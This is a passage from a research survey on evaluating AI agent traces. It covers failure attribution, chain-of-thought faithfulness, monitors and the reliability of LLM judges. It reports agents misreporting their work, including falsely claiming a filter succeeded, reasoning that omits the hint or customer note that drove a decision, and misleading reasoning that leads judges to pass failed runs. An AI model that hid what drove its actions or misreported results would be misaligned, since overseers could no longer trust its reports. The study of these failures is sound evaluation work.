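Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, but people designed one, Magentic-One, in which a coordinating agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code. Three experts spent 84 hours identifying the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

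The researchers tried three ways of using GPT-4o for the same job. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table averages the results over both kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
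| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving the log | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for finding the step barely beat guessing. The step-by-step method also has a design flaw because it stops at the first mistake, so on Run E even a perfect reader would stop at step 1. Naming the agent is easier because one agent may act many times in a run, so a judge can pick the wrong step and still blame the right agent. Totals were more reliable than single verdicts, and all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often in Magentic-One.

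Scores have since risen. *FALAT* (2026), a method that searches along the dependencies between steps, found the exact step in 46.0% of the algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% of the Magentic-One runs. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026) reported a method that traces handoffs and repeated values back from the final result, then gives a model the relevant steps in a single call. In its four main tests, it beat the best of ten earlier methods by about 2 to 3 percentage points while using 66% to 90% fewer tokens. FALAT was not among the ten, so these results do not show which method is better.

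Some of the labels in Who&When are also questionable. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs and found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Annotators could only blame an agent, so they had no way to record the harness as the cause. In most of these runs, they blamed an agent other than the coordinator. That agent may well have made an earlier mistake, but nobody knows whether the run would have recovered if the filter had not ended it.

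Wang and colleagues also had Claude read 95 failed runs, most of them from Who&When, and mark the earliest error that led to each failure. The median error came 18% of the way through the run. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, it came before the step that people had labelled decisive. In 72% of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures depend on one model's reading, though the researchers checked its choices against the human labels.

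A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids disputes over labels by using deliberately created failures. Its builders planted one error in a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed (*ReCast*, 2026), so the planted step is decisive by construction. The dataset has 12,326 such runs. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested three judges on 311 of them, in which an agent plays a household text game. GPT-4.1 found the planted step in 58.8% of these runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%.

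However, planted errors can be recognisable from their wording. A simple classifier, given only the reasoning from one step at a time, found the planted step in all 311 of those runs. On a different dataset, AFTraj, a similar classifier found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of errors that agents had made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the agents' own. Scores on natural failures are therefore the better guide for a developer. On natural failures, the models that Xu and Gao tested located the first faulty turn in little more than half of the runs.

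### One call per trace

Many of these methods call a model several times per trace, which becomes expensive for a company with thousands of runs a day. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, a system built at Huawei that calls a model only once per trace.

Before any new trace arrives, a model studies past tool outputs and writes text patterns that indicate a warning or an error. For each new trace, ordinary code uses these patterns to mark suspicious steps, replaces repeated text with short references, and shortens the trace to at most 50,000 characters. It cuts the longest outputs of normal steps first and keeps more of the text in steps marked as errors. The judge then reads the shortened trace and returns the likely failure steps, their causes and a set of scores.

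Phan and colleagues compared the system with AgentRx, which makes several calls per trace, on 73 failed runs from Magentic-One and τ-bench's retail tasks. GPT-5 mini was the judge for both.

| | AgentRx | LiteTrajEval |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per trace | 3.4 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Time per trace | 219 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Failures located within three steps, Magentic-One | 35 of 78 | 64 of 78 |
| Failures located within three steps, retail | 16 of 31 | 23 of 31 |

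The savings are clear, but the accuracy comparison favours a judge that names many steps, because a labelled failure counts as located if any of those steps falls near it, and extra steps aren't penalised. In one retail run, a customer wanted to cancel only a garden hose from a larger order. AgentRx named one step, where the agent had written to the customer and called a tool in the same message. This broke a rule but had nothing to do with the failure. LiteTrajEval named three: step 31, where the agent wrongly said it could cancel the hose alone; step 33, where it cancelled the whole order; and step 35, where it reported this without acknowledging the mistake. The human label was step 33. LiteTrajEval's answer is much more useful, but naming three steps also gave it three chances to match the label.

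Step 31 is arguably the decisive error in that run under Zhang and colleagues' rule, which picks the earliest step where a correct action would have prevented the failure. An honest answer there would probably have saved the order. The annotators instead chose the step that did the damage, and a developer would want to know about both.

Using a single call also has drawbacks. The system missed several retail failures that arose on the customer's side, such as wrong information or a missing confirmation, because its prompt focused on tools and the agent's reasoning. Shortening a trace can also remove the detail that would explain a failure, although the average retail trace already fitted within the limit. Every test run had failed, so the experiment could not measure how often the system would wrongly flag a successful run.

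### Running the counterfactual

A judge that reads a finished trace can only estimate what would have happened if a step had been different. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a claim about the cause of a failure should rest on running the alternative, or on a method validated against such runs.

For Run E, an engineer would restore the refund desk's database to its state after step 4, replace the payment of EUR 120.00 with one of EUR 108.00, and let the agent continue. The engineer would then do the same for step 1, replacing order 1024 with 1042. Because the agent may behave differently each time, each version needs several continuations, and the result is a difference in success rates:

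effect of a step = P(success if corrected) − P(success if left as it was)

Suppose the agent succeeded in 19 of 20 continuations after the first correction and 2 of 20 after the second, and almost always failed when it continued from the uncorrected steps. The payment would then be the main cause of the failure. A graded answer like this also works better for failures with several causes.

The restored environment has to behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 mid-run states in a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then continued each one with a fixed script in place of a model. The restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 cases at a failure rate of 5%, and in 20 at a rate of 20%. Five restored copies of the same state always agreed, so comparing copies would not have exposed the problem. The saved states omitted the position in the random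 number sequence that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every restored run matched the original.

None of these differences changed the final result, but the experiment did not measure whether they would affect a real model's choices. Exact replay may be impossible with a model hosted by another company, so the practical option is to continue the run several times from each suspected step. Because each step needs its own set of runs, a cheap judge is still useful for deciding which steps to test.

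## What the agent's written reasoning can show

A judge marking the steps of a trace usually reads the agent's thoughts as well as its calls. The calls show what the agent did, but a thought may leave out the real reason for a call.

### Soundness, agreement and faithfulness

Evaluators can ask three separate questions about a piece of written reasoning:

- Soundness: are its facts right, and does its conclusion follow from them under the rules?
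- Agreement: did the agent do what the reasoning concluded?
- Faithfulness: does the reasoning report what in fact drove the decision?

The table shows three runs on Ana's request in which the answers differ. In each, the eligibility check has just authorised EUR 108.00.

| Run | Thought before the payment | Payment | Sound | Agrees | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | "The check authorised EUR 108.00, so I will refund that." | EUR 120.00 | yes | no | no |
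| G | "Kettles have no refund window, so Ana qualifies. I will refund the authorised EUR 108.00." | EUR 108.00 | no | yes | yes |
| H | "The check authorised EUR 108.00, so I will refund that." | EUR 108.00 | yes | yes | no |

In Run F, nothing in the thought explains the EUR 120.00. In Run G, the agent misread the policy, which sets a 30-day window, and acted on the misreading. The payment was correct only because Ana had asked in time. In Run H, the agent paid because a note on Ana's customer record described her as a valued customer. It would have paid even if the check had rejected her order.

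An evaluator can find the fault in Run F by comparing the thought with the call, and the fault in Run G by comparing the thought with the policy. But Run H looks just like a correct run, so to expose its fault the evaluator has to change something, such as making the check reject the order, and see whether the agent still pays.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call written reasoning faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision. The reasoning doesn't have to describe every internal computation. They list soundness as a condition for faithfulness, but acknowledge that it isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report that bad reasoning accurately, as in Run G.

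### Testing soundness and agreement

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker, where a program can calculate a reasonable action for every decision. In one set-up, the agent wrote four labelled lines before acting: its chance of winning, the price of staying in as a share of the pot, a rule for choosing an action, and its decision.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled its decisions, it acted against them only 0.7% of the time. When Wang instead used a simple program to find the decision in free text, the apparent rate was 26.4%, because the reasoning often mentioned several options and the program picked the wrong one. The setup partly explains the low rate, though, since the agent stated its decision just before acting and only had to repeat it.

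Soundness was worse. Wang analysed 653 decisions in which Haiku departed from the program's choice. In 218 of them, Haiku's estimates were reasonable but its decision broke the rule it had just written. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed only 16.7% to break even on a call. Under its rule it should have raised, but it only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Almost all these errors were too cautious, and telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved them. The same fault accounted for only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors.

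In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested three families of agents that operate phone apps from screenshots. They found that correct reasoning followed by a wrong action was more common than wrong reasoning followed by a correct action. The details of an action had to match too, so an agent that chose the right button but tapped the wrong place would count as a mismatch. The researchers used another model to infer the intended action from the reasoning, and its misreadings may account for some of the mismatches.

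### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Most tests of faithfulness add a hint to a question and look for cases where the hint changes the model's answer. They then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In an early experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Turpin and colleagues (2023) rearranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, and justified their answers without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

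Those models reasoned only when prompted to. Later tests covered reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Barez and colleagues report that, in a test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, and another claimed that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

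These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. For the professor hint, the judge's rate was 54%. A second method, which accepted any matching keyword and sent only the remaining cases to judges, gave 97%. Much of that gap probably comes from cases where the model named the professor in its reasoning but didn't say that the professor's view had decided its answer. Similarly, an agent at the refund desk could mention the note on Ana's record without admitting that it acted on it.

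Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. In those cases, the reasoning had helped produce the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

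They also sampled each answer repeatedly. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples from Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the model compresses its reasoning and sometimes leaves the hint out. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of independent samples would also have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. For two other types of hint, extra samples made little difference.

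The objection is a fair point about what "unfaithful" means, but it does little to help someone evaluating an agent. An evaluator normally has one trace of each run, and a trace that omits the note that led to a payment is misleading even if compression caused the omission.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

In most hint tests, the hint is part of the question, whereas an agent gets much of its information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether this difference matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, together with evidence of the user's own views. The same wording appeared in either the user's message or a tool's output. The evidence was either a plain summary of those views or raw material, such as emails and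 browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

A judge then looked for an explicit decision in the reasoning to tailor the answer to the user. The researchers calculated

unreported use = (share of answers that follow the user's view) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision).

If half the answers followed the user's view and the agent acknowledged this in its reasoning for 60% of those, 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) would follow the user's view without acknowledging it.

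All 15 models stated the decision in their reasoning less often when the evidence came from a tool or when they had to infer the user's views. Unreported use of evidence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool outputs than for user messages. Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed this gap for seven of them, but in four of those seven, this was mainly because unreported use of evidence in user messages rose.

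This is the situation in Run H, where the note comes from the customer lookup. The experiment still differs from a working agent, because the researchers wrote the tool call themselves and the model only continued from its result. The questions also asked for opinions, and a model may not mention adapting to the user because doing so is so ordinary.

### Whether the decision comes first

Reasoning could also be unfaithful because the model settles on an action before it starts to write. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such early decisions in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal activations whether the model would call a tool. Using activations from before the model had written any reasoning, the probe scored above 0.90 on AUROC. This is the probability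 that the probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, and chance is 0.5.

A probe might only be detecting features of the request, such as whether a suitable tool is available. So the researchers also added or subtracted the activation pattern associated with calling a tool. At the strongest settings, this reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, test and direction. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool was a volume control. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music, but with the pattern added, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

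In this example, the written reasoning justified a choice that the researchers had induced. But they kept altering the model's activations while it reasoned, so the experiment doesn't show that the choice was final before the reasoning began.

Other work suggests that some decisions form during reasoning. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) also studied Qwen3-4B. Its detector for unneeded tool calls had an average precision of 0.083 before the reasoning and 0.676 at the end (1 is perfect), though signs of a missing call were already clear at the start. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes could read a reasoning model's decision to intervene only near the end of its reasoning, whereas a version that decided without reasoning had made its decision beforehand.

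These results are compatible if a model often leans towards an action from the start but its reasoning can still lead it to a mistake. An evaluator can't tell from the text alone which happened.

### Evaluators with and without the reasoning

Gema and colleagues tested whether even unfaithful reasoning could help an evaluator detect problems. They asked a monitor, a model that reads transcripts, to detect when an answer had been tailored to the user. With the conversation, answer and reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73. Including the reasoning raised its AUROC by 0.010 to 0.019 when the evidence was in the user's message, but produced no detectable gain when the evidence came from a tool. The weaker GPT-4o-mini gained 0.020 to 0.027 in every condition.

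*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger benefit from reading the reasoning. Looped models pass text through the same layers several times. Monitors given only the models' final answers did far worse than monitors given the reasoning. In several examples, the answer was short and left out the cue that had influenced it, while the cue was discussed explicitly in the reasoning.

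The difference may be explained by how much an answer reveals. A long answer that takes the user's side is evidence of tailoring, but a short one gives the monitor little evidence. In both studies, the monitors that weren't shown the reasoning judged final answers, so the results don't show how much reasoning adds to a full record of tool calls and observations. At the refund desk, the reasoning wouldn't help check that approval came before payment, but it could reveal that the agent misread the policy in Run G.

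An agent's reasoning can also make an evaluation less accurate. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that misleading reasoning can cause judges to pass failed runs even when the actions and observations are unchanged. A judge should therefore treat a thought such as "I have checked the policy" as a claim and look for the tool call that supports it.

### Whether to score the reasoning

Flynt leaves reasoning out of GroundEval's scores because chains of thought are not always faithful. He scores only observable events, such as which documents the agent opened. The software still shows the agent's narration beside its tool calls so that people can inspect a result. Cao and colleagues, whose audit also covers behaviour, acknowledge that this approach cannot detect flawed reasoning that happens to produce correct output. They suggest logging the reasoning too, which would take more time and tokens.

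Run G supports Cao and colleagues because every call is correct and only the thought shows that the agent misunderstood the policy. Run H supports Flynt because a judge that rewarded good reasoning would credit the agent for a reason it did not act on.

An evaluator can accept both points by using the agent's reasoning to choose what to test. The thought in Run G is a reason to test the agent on a kettle whose refund window has closed, which will show whether the misunderstanding matters. Such tests are still needed when the thought is sound. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend keeping chain-of-thought for communication and monitoring, but not relying on it as an explanation without further checks.

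*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) sets a lower standard than faithfulness. A reader only has to be able to tell from the reasoning that a model is taking a dangerous action. This requires the incriminating reasoning to appear in readable form whenever the action is too hard to carry out without it. A complicated fraud might be that hard, but a model can skip an eligibility check without any reasoning, so rules about single tool calls are better checked in the calls themselves.

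When incriminating reasoning appears, it can help explain a violation. *Mind the GAP* (2026) counts cases in which an agent names a risk in its reasoning but makes a forbidden tool call anyway. A rule checker would catch the call without the reasoning, but the reasoning suggests that the agent had not simply overlooked the risk.

### When the provider hides the reasoning

Many current traces contain only a summary of the agent's reasoning, or no reasoning at all. A summary is weaker evidence of soundness than the full text, because the model that wrote it may have introduced a mistake or left one out. It is also weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a reason missing from the summary may have been in the original text.

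The final reply is a poor substitute for the written reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing hints they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option, which gave them little reason to mention hints in their answers.

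Agreement is easier to test, because the developer can require the agent to state its decision in a separate field. In Wang's experiment, DeepSeek-Reasoner returned its reasoning separately from its answer, but Wang could still compare its labelled decisions with its actions. The label was missing from 38% of the model's responses, so a developer would need to enforce the format.

Evaluators can also test what influences an agent without reading its reasoning. For Run H, they could repeat the same request several times with the note on Ana's record and several times without it, while the eligibility check rejects the order. If the agent pays only when the note is there, the note is affecting its decisions.

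Hidden reasoning also complicates comparisons between models. *Semantic Deception* (2025) compared reasoning models from two companies, but the chain of thought was readable only for DeepSeek's R1, not for OpenAI's o1. If an evaluator deducts points for unsound reasoning, a model with visible reasoning can lose points for mistakes that would go unnoticed in a model with hidden reasoning. A fair comparison should score only what every trace contains, normally the calls, observations and replies.

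## How far to trust a model that judges traces

AgentProcessBench and TRAIL showed that judges often fail to locate or classify an agent's errors. A more basic question is whether judges can tell a faulty run from a correct one.

Researchers often decide how far to trust a judge by its recall, the share of faulty runs that it flags. Recall is not enough on its own, because a judge that flags every run has perfect recall. Reporting the false-alarm rate too, the share of correct runs that the judge flags, exposes this problem but can miss others. Suppose a judge flags runs that end in refunds and passes runs that end in escalations, whatever the agent did. If most of the faulty test runs end in refunds and most of the correct ones in escalations, the judge will have high recall and few false alarms even though it can't detect faults.

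### Paired discrimination

Mohammadi avoids this problem by comparing each faulty run with its clean parent, the correct run from which he made it by a single edit. Both runs concern the same customer, order and policy. Paired discrimination is

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean parents flagged).

In one of his tests, a judge assessed 50 runs in which the agent had added an invented promise to its reply, along with the 50 clean runs they were derived from. The pairs divide as follows.

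| | Parent flagged | Parent not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty run flagged | 15 | 10 |
| Faulty run not flagged | 2 | 23 |

The judge flagged 25 of the 50 faulty runs, so its recall was 50%. But it also flagged 17 of the parents, or 34%, so Δ is 0.50 − 0.34 = 0.16. The 15 pairs in which it flagged both runs cancel out. That leaves 10 pairs in which it flagged only the faulty run and 2 in which it flagged only the parent, and (10 − 2)/50 is also 0.16. A judge that flags everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

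### Four judges at the refund desk

Mohammadi gave the judges the same 400 refund-desk runs he had used to test his rule checker. Of these, 100 were correct and 300 had a planted fault. He calls a fault silent if the run still ends in the required refund or escalation, and loud if it does not. The set has 175 silent faults and 125 loud ones.

Two of the judges used Qwen2.5-14B, a model small enough to run on a workstation. The reply-only judge received just the request and the final reply. The step-checking judge received the whole trace and checked each step against the written procedure. Mohammadi also ran the step-checking prompt on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tried a majority vote over three step-checking verdicts from Qwen.

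| Judge | Recall | Recall, silent | Recall, loud | False alarms | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply-only, Qwen 14B | 61% | 45% | 84% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Step-checking, Qwen 14B | 86% | 77% | 98% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Step-checking, Llama 8B | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Majority of three, Qwen 14B | 84% | 76% | 96% | 1% | 0.81 |

The last column covers the 251 faulty runs whose parents were among the 100 correct runs.

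The Llama judge had the highest recall of the four, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones. Its flags therefore did little to separate faulty runs from correct ones, though it named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged.

The results by type of fault show what the reply-only judge's 61% consists of.

| Planted fault | Outcome | Reply-only: recall (Δ) | Step-checking: recall (Δ) |
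|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | silent | 34% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Invented product code | silent | 34% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refund without eligibility check | half silent, half loud | 74% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Full refund despite a fee | loud | 76% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Stops early | loud | 100% (0.66) | 96% (0.96) |
| Invented promise | silent | 50% (0.16) | 18% (0.18) |

Only an early stop or an invented promise changes the reply. For the other four faults, the reply-only judge received the same text as it did for the clean parent trace, so its recall on them was the rate at which it flagged correct replies. It flagged 23 of 34 correct replies for refunds, 10 of 16 for orders already refunded, and 0 of 50 for the other escalations. Skipped checks and wrong amounts can occur only where a refund is due, which is where this judge flagged correct replies most often, so it appeared to be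 good at catching these two faults.

Recall is still misleading when silent and loud faults are scored separately. The reply-only judge's recall was 84% on loud faults, with a Δ of 0.39, and 45% on silent faults, with a Δ of only 0.05. The judge was not given the trajectory, and it flagged the clean parents nearly as often as it flagged the silent faults. Im nevertheless cites the 45% as the rate at which judges recall defects within a trajectory when the final answer is correct.

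### What the judge sees and what it is asked

The reply-only and step-checking judges had different instructions as well as different evidence, so either could explain the gap between them. Mohammadi therefore published his predictions and then tested all four combinations of instructions and evidence with Qwen. This time he also had the missing parents judged, which gave 141 correct runs and a parent for each of the 300 faulty ones.

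| Evidence | Instruction | False alarms | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | judge the reply | 23% | 0 | 0.46 |
| Reply only | check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Whole trace | judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Whole trace | check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

A judge has to see the steps to catch faults that leave the reply unchanged, whatever its instruction. The instruction still matters when the judge can see the steps. When Mohammadi showed the judge the whole trace but asked only about the reply, it flagged all 100 refunds made without a check or for the wrong amount. But it flagged only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 wrong tools, faults that had not affected the customer.

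The rerun also showed that recall can be unstable. Mohammadi had updated the software that runs the model between the two experiments, but the model and the reply-only prompt stayed the same. The reply-only judge's verdict changed on 111 of the 400 runs. Its recall on the four reply-unchanged faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, although its Δ on them was zero in both experiments.

### Why invented promises got through

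The step-checking judge caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises, although its prompt included the rule that a reply may state only what the observations support and listed unsupported claims as a type of fault. In one run with the promise about a cancelled subscription, the judge went through all six steps and concluded, with a confidence of 0.92, that the agent had followed the procedure.

By Mohammadi's keyword count, the judge discussed the reply in 39 of its 41 explanations for the missed promises, and in 11 it named the invented content and accepted it, so it had not simply overlooked the reply. It seems to have treated the reply as one more step to mark as done, without comparing each statement with the observations, though this is only an inference from its written reasoning.

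The 18% recall could have been near zero or far higher if Mohammadi had used different invented sentences. The judge flagged one of the four, which offered a EUR 10 voucher as an apology, in all 8 runs. It flagged the other three only once in 42 runs combined.

### Why voting did not help

Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict is common practice. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to make scores more reliable, and treats variation between verdicts as a sign of an inconsistent judge. The method works when errors are independent and each verdict is usually right. If each of three verdicts has an 80% chance of catching a fault, the majority catches it 90% of the time. But if each has only a 30% chance, the majority catches it 22% of the time, which is worse than a single verdict.

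At the refund desk, the majority vote missed 42 invented promises. In 32 of these cases none of the three verdicts flagged the run, and in the other ten only one did. Voting took three times as long as a single verdict, with no measurable gain. Flagging a run whenever any one verdict did would have raised recall on invented promises from 16% to 36%, but also caused more false alarms. The three verdicts were unanimous in 357 of the 400 runs, including many that the judge got wrong.

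### Precision on live traffic

Three-quarters of the test runs were faulty, but most runs in a working system are probably fine. When faults are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections, so the relevant measure is precision, the share of flagged runs that are faulty.

Suppose the refund desk handles 10,000 requests and 5% of the runs are faulty. At its measured recall, the step-checking judge flags 428 of the 500 faulty runs. If it never raises a false alarm, its precision is 1.00. But 100 correct runs without a false alarm are also consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. At that rate it would flag 344 of the 9,500 correct runs as well, and its precision would be

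428 / (428 + 344) = 0.55.

So the experiment can't show whether every alert is real or nearly half are false. Mohammadi would have needed about 735 correct runs without a false alarm to show that precision is at least 0.90 with the same recall and fault rate. The reply-only judge's precision would be 0.09.

### Faults the model made itself

Mohammadi also tested judges on 60 runs in which Qwen2.5-14B handled the requests. His rule checker and outcome check found 13 of these runs faulty, all because the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same session. In a planted early stop, the agent writes that it is looking into the matter and will reply later. In the 7 runs the judge missed, which resembled none of the planted faults, the agent had looked up the order and then sent an answer that read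 like a resolution.

The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, compared with 4 for the step-checking judge. On these runs, the reply-only judge separated faulty from acceptable about as well as the step-checking judge did. Stopping early is the fault it was best at detecting, which makes this result less surprising.

Thirteen faulty runs are too few for a firm estimate, since 6 of 13 is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 75%. The rule checker also can't detect when the agent uses the wrong tool or invents a promise, and the same model acted as agent and judge. Still, the fall from 44 of 50 to 6 of 13 is another reason not to quote recall on planted faults as if it applied to natural ones.

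The main experiment also covers only one environment and two small models, and each faulty run breaks one rule at one step. In 75 of the loud faults, the reply states the authorised amount although the agent paid the full price, which gives the step-checking judge an extra clue. This mismatch did not occur when Qwen made refunds itself, because it always reported the amount it had paid. The reply-only judge's result of zero on faults that leave the reply unchanged does carry over to other models, because the judge's input is the same with or without the fault.

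### A clinical test with larger judges

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used the same paired design on a simulated hospital record system, where agents look up test results and order drugs. She made 416 faulty runs from correct ones by planting errors such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six open-weight models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, judged them. She also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields in a request, to check whether the judges reacted to any change at all, and they mostly did not react to these edits.

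The table shows the average results when the judges had to examine each step for errors. Δ is for faults that left the final answer unchanged.

| What the judge saw | Δ | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | −0.01 | 54% |
| Answer and tool calls | 0.46 | 39% |
| Answer, calls and observations | 0.81 | 7% |
| All of these and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 6% |

The observations mattered almost as much as the tool calls, because without them a judge cannot check whether a dose fits the test result. Including the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made values the agent had misreported harder to detect.

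Misreported values were the hardest faults for these judges too, with a Δ of 0.45 when they were given everything. Ghafouri read 40 explanations in which a judge had called a faulty run safe. In nine of them, the judge wrote that the reported value contradicted the record. This resembles the accepted promises at the refund desk and suggests that the problem is not limited to one small model.

Other results from the refund desk seem less likely to apply elsewhere. Qwen3 8B reached a Δ of 0.67, so a judge of that size can work. Combining all six models raised Δ only from 0.81 to about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. A medical version of one model did worse than the general version and missed four of nine tenfold overdoses. Of the strongest judge's alerts, 63% would be real at a fault rate of 5%, but only 25% at a fault rate of 1%.

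### Judges compared with people

Researchers can also test a judge on ordinary runs, without planting faults, by comparing its verdicts with people's labels. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) did this in *AgentRewardBench* with 1,302 runs by web agents on five benchmarks. Experts recorded whether each agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated actions without making progress. A second annotator relabelled some of the runs and agreed with the first about success in 89.3% of them.

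In this kind of study, the judge's task is to identify successful runs, so precision here is the share of runs called successful that really were, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge recognised. None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision. The best, GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, so about three in ten of the runs it called successful had failed.

The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%. One check rejected a full sentence that correctly named Acadia National Park, because it required the name alone. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, the GPT-4o agent's success rate was 42.3% according to the experts. The judge's estimate was higher, at 50.0%, and the rule-based estimate was lower, at 25.6%.

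Judges often accepted the agent's account of what it had done. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Another agent was asked to buy a box of cereal but only added it to the shopping cart, and the judge described the cereal as purchased.

Newer models make different mistakes. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus against the same labels. Their precision was 77% to 89%, but they recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs.

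Part of this apparent strictness may come from the labels. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labeled successful and disagreed with eight of those labels. In one of the eight runs, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot. A judge that correctly rejected this run would score lower on recall. The review used one expert and the team's own criteria, so it does not establish an error rate for the whole dataset.

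The researchers' own judge, built on GPT-5.2, lists the criteria for success before it is given the run, then finds the most relevant screenshots for each. On 106 runs labelled by outside annotators, it accepted 8% of the failures and rejected 31% of the successes. It agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.58, against 0.53 to 0.57). It accepted only 1% of the failures on the 140 runs used to develop it, but the 8% figure is the better guide to how it will perform on new data.

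*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods of judging phone agents, with five models, on 931 labelled runs. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and the choice of judge could move an agent by up to 13 places in a ranking. Among the runs that at least four of five methods misjudged, most of the errors with GPT-5-mini were successful runs that the judge rejected (30 of 48), while nearly all of those with Qwen2.5-VL were failed runs that it accepted (71 of 78). Changing the judge's model may therefore change an agent's score even if the agent stays the same.

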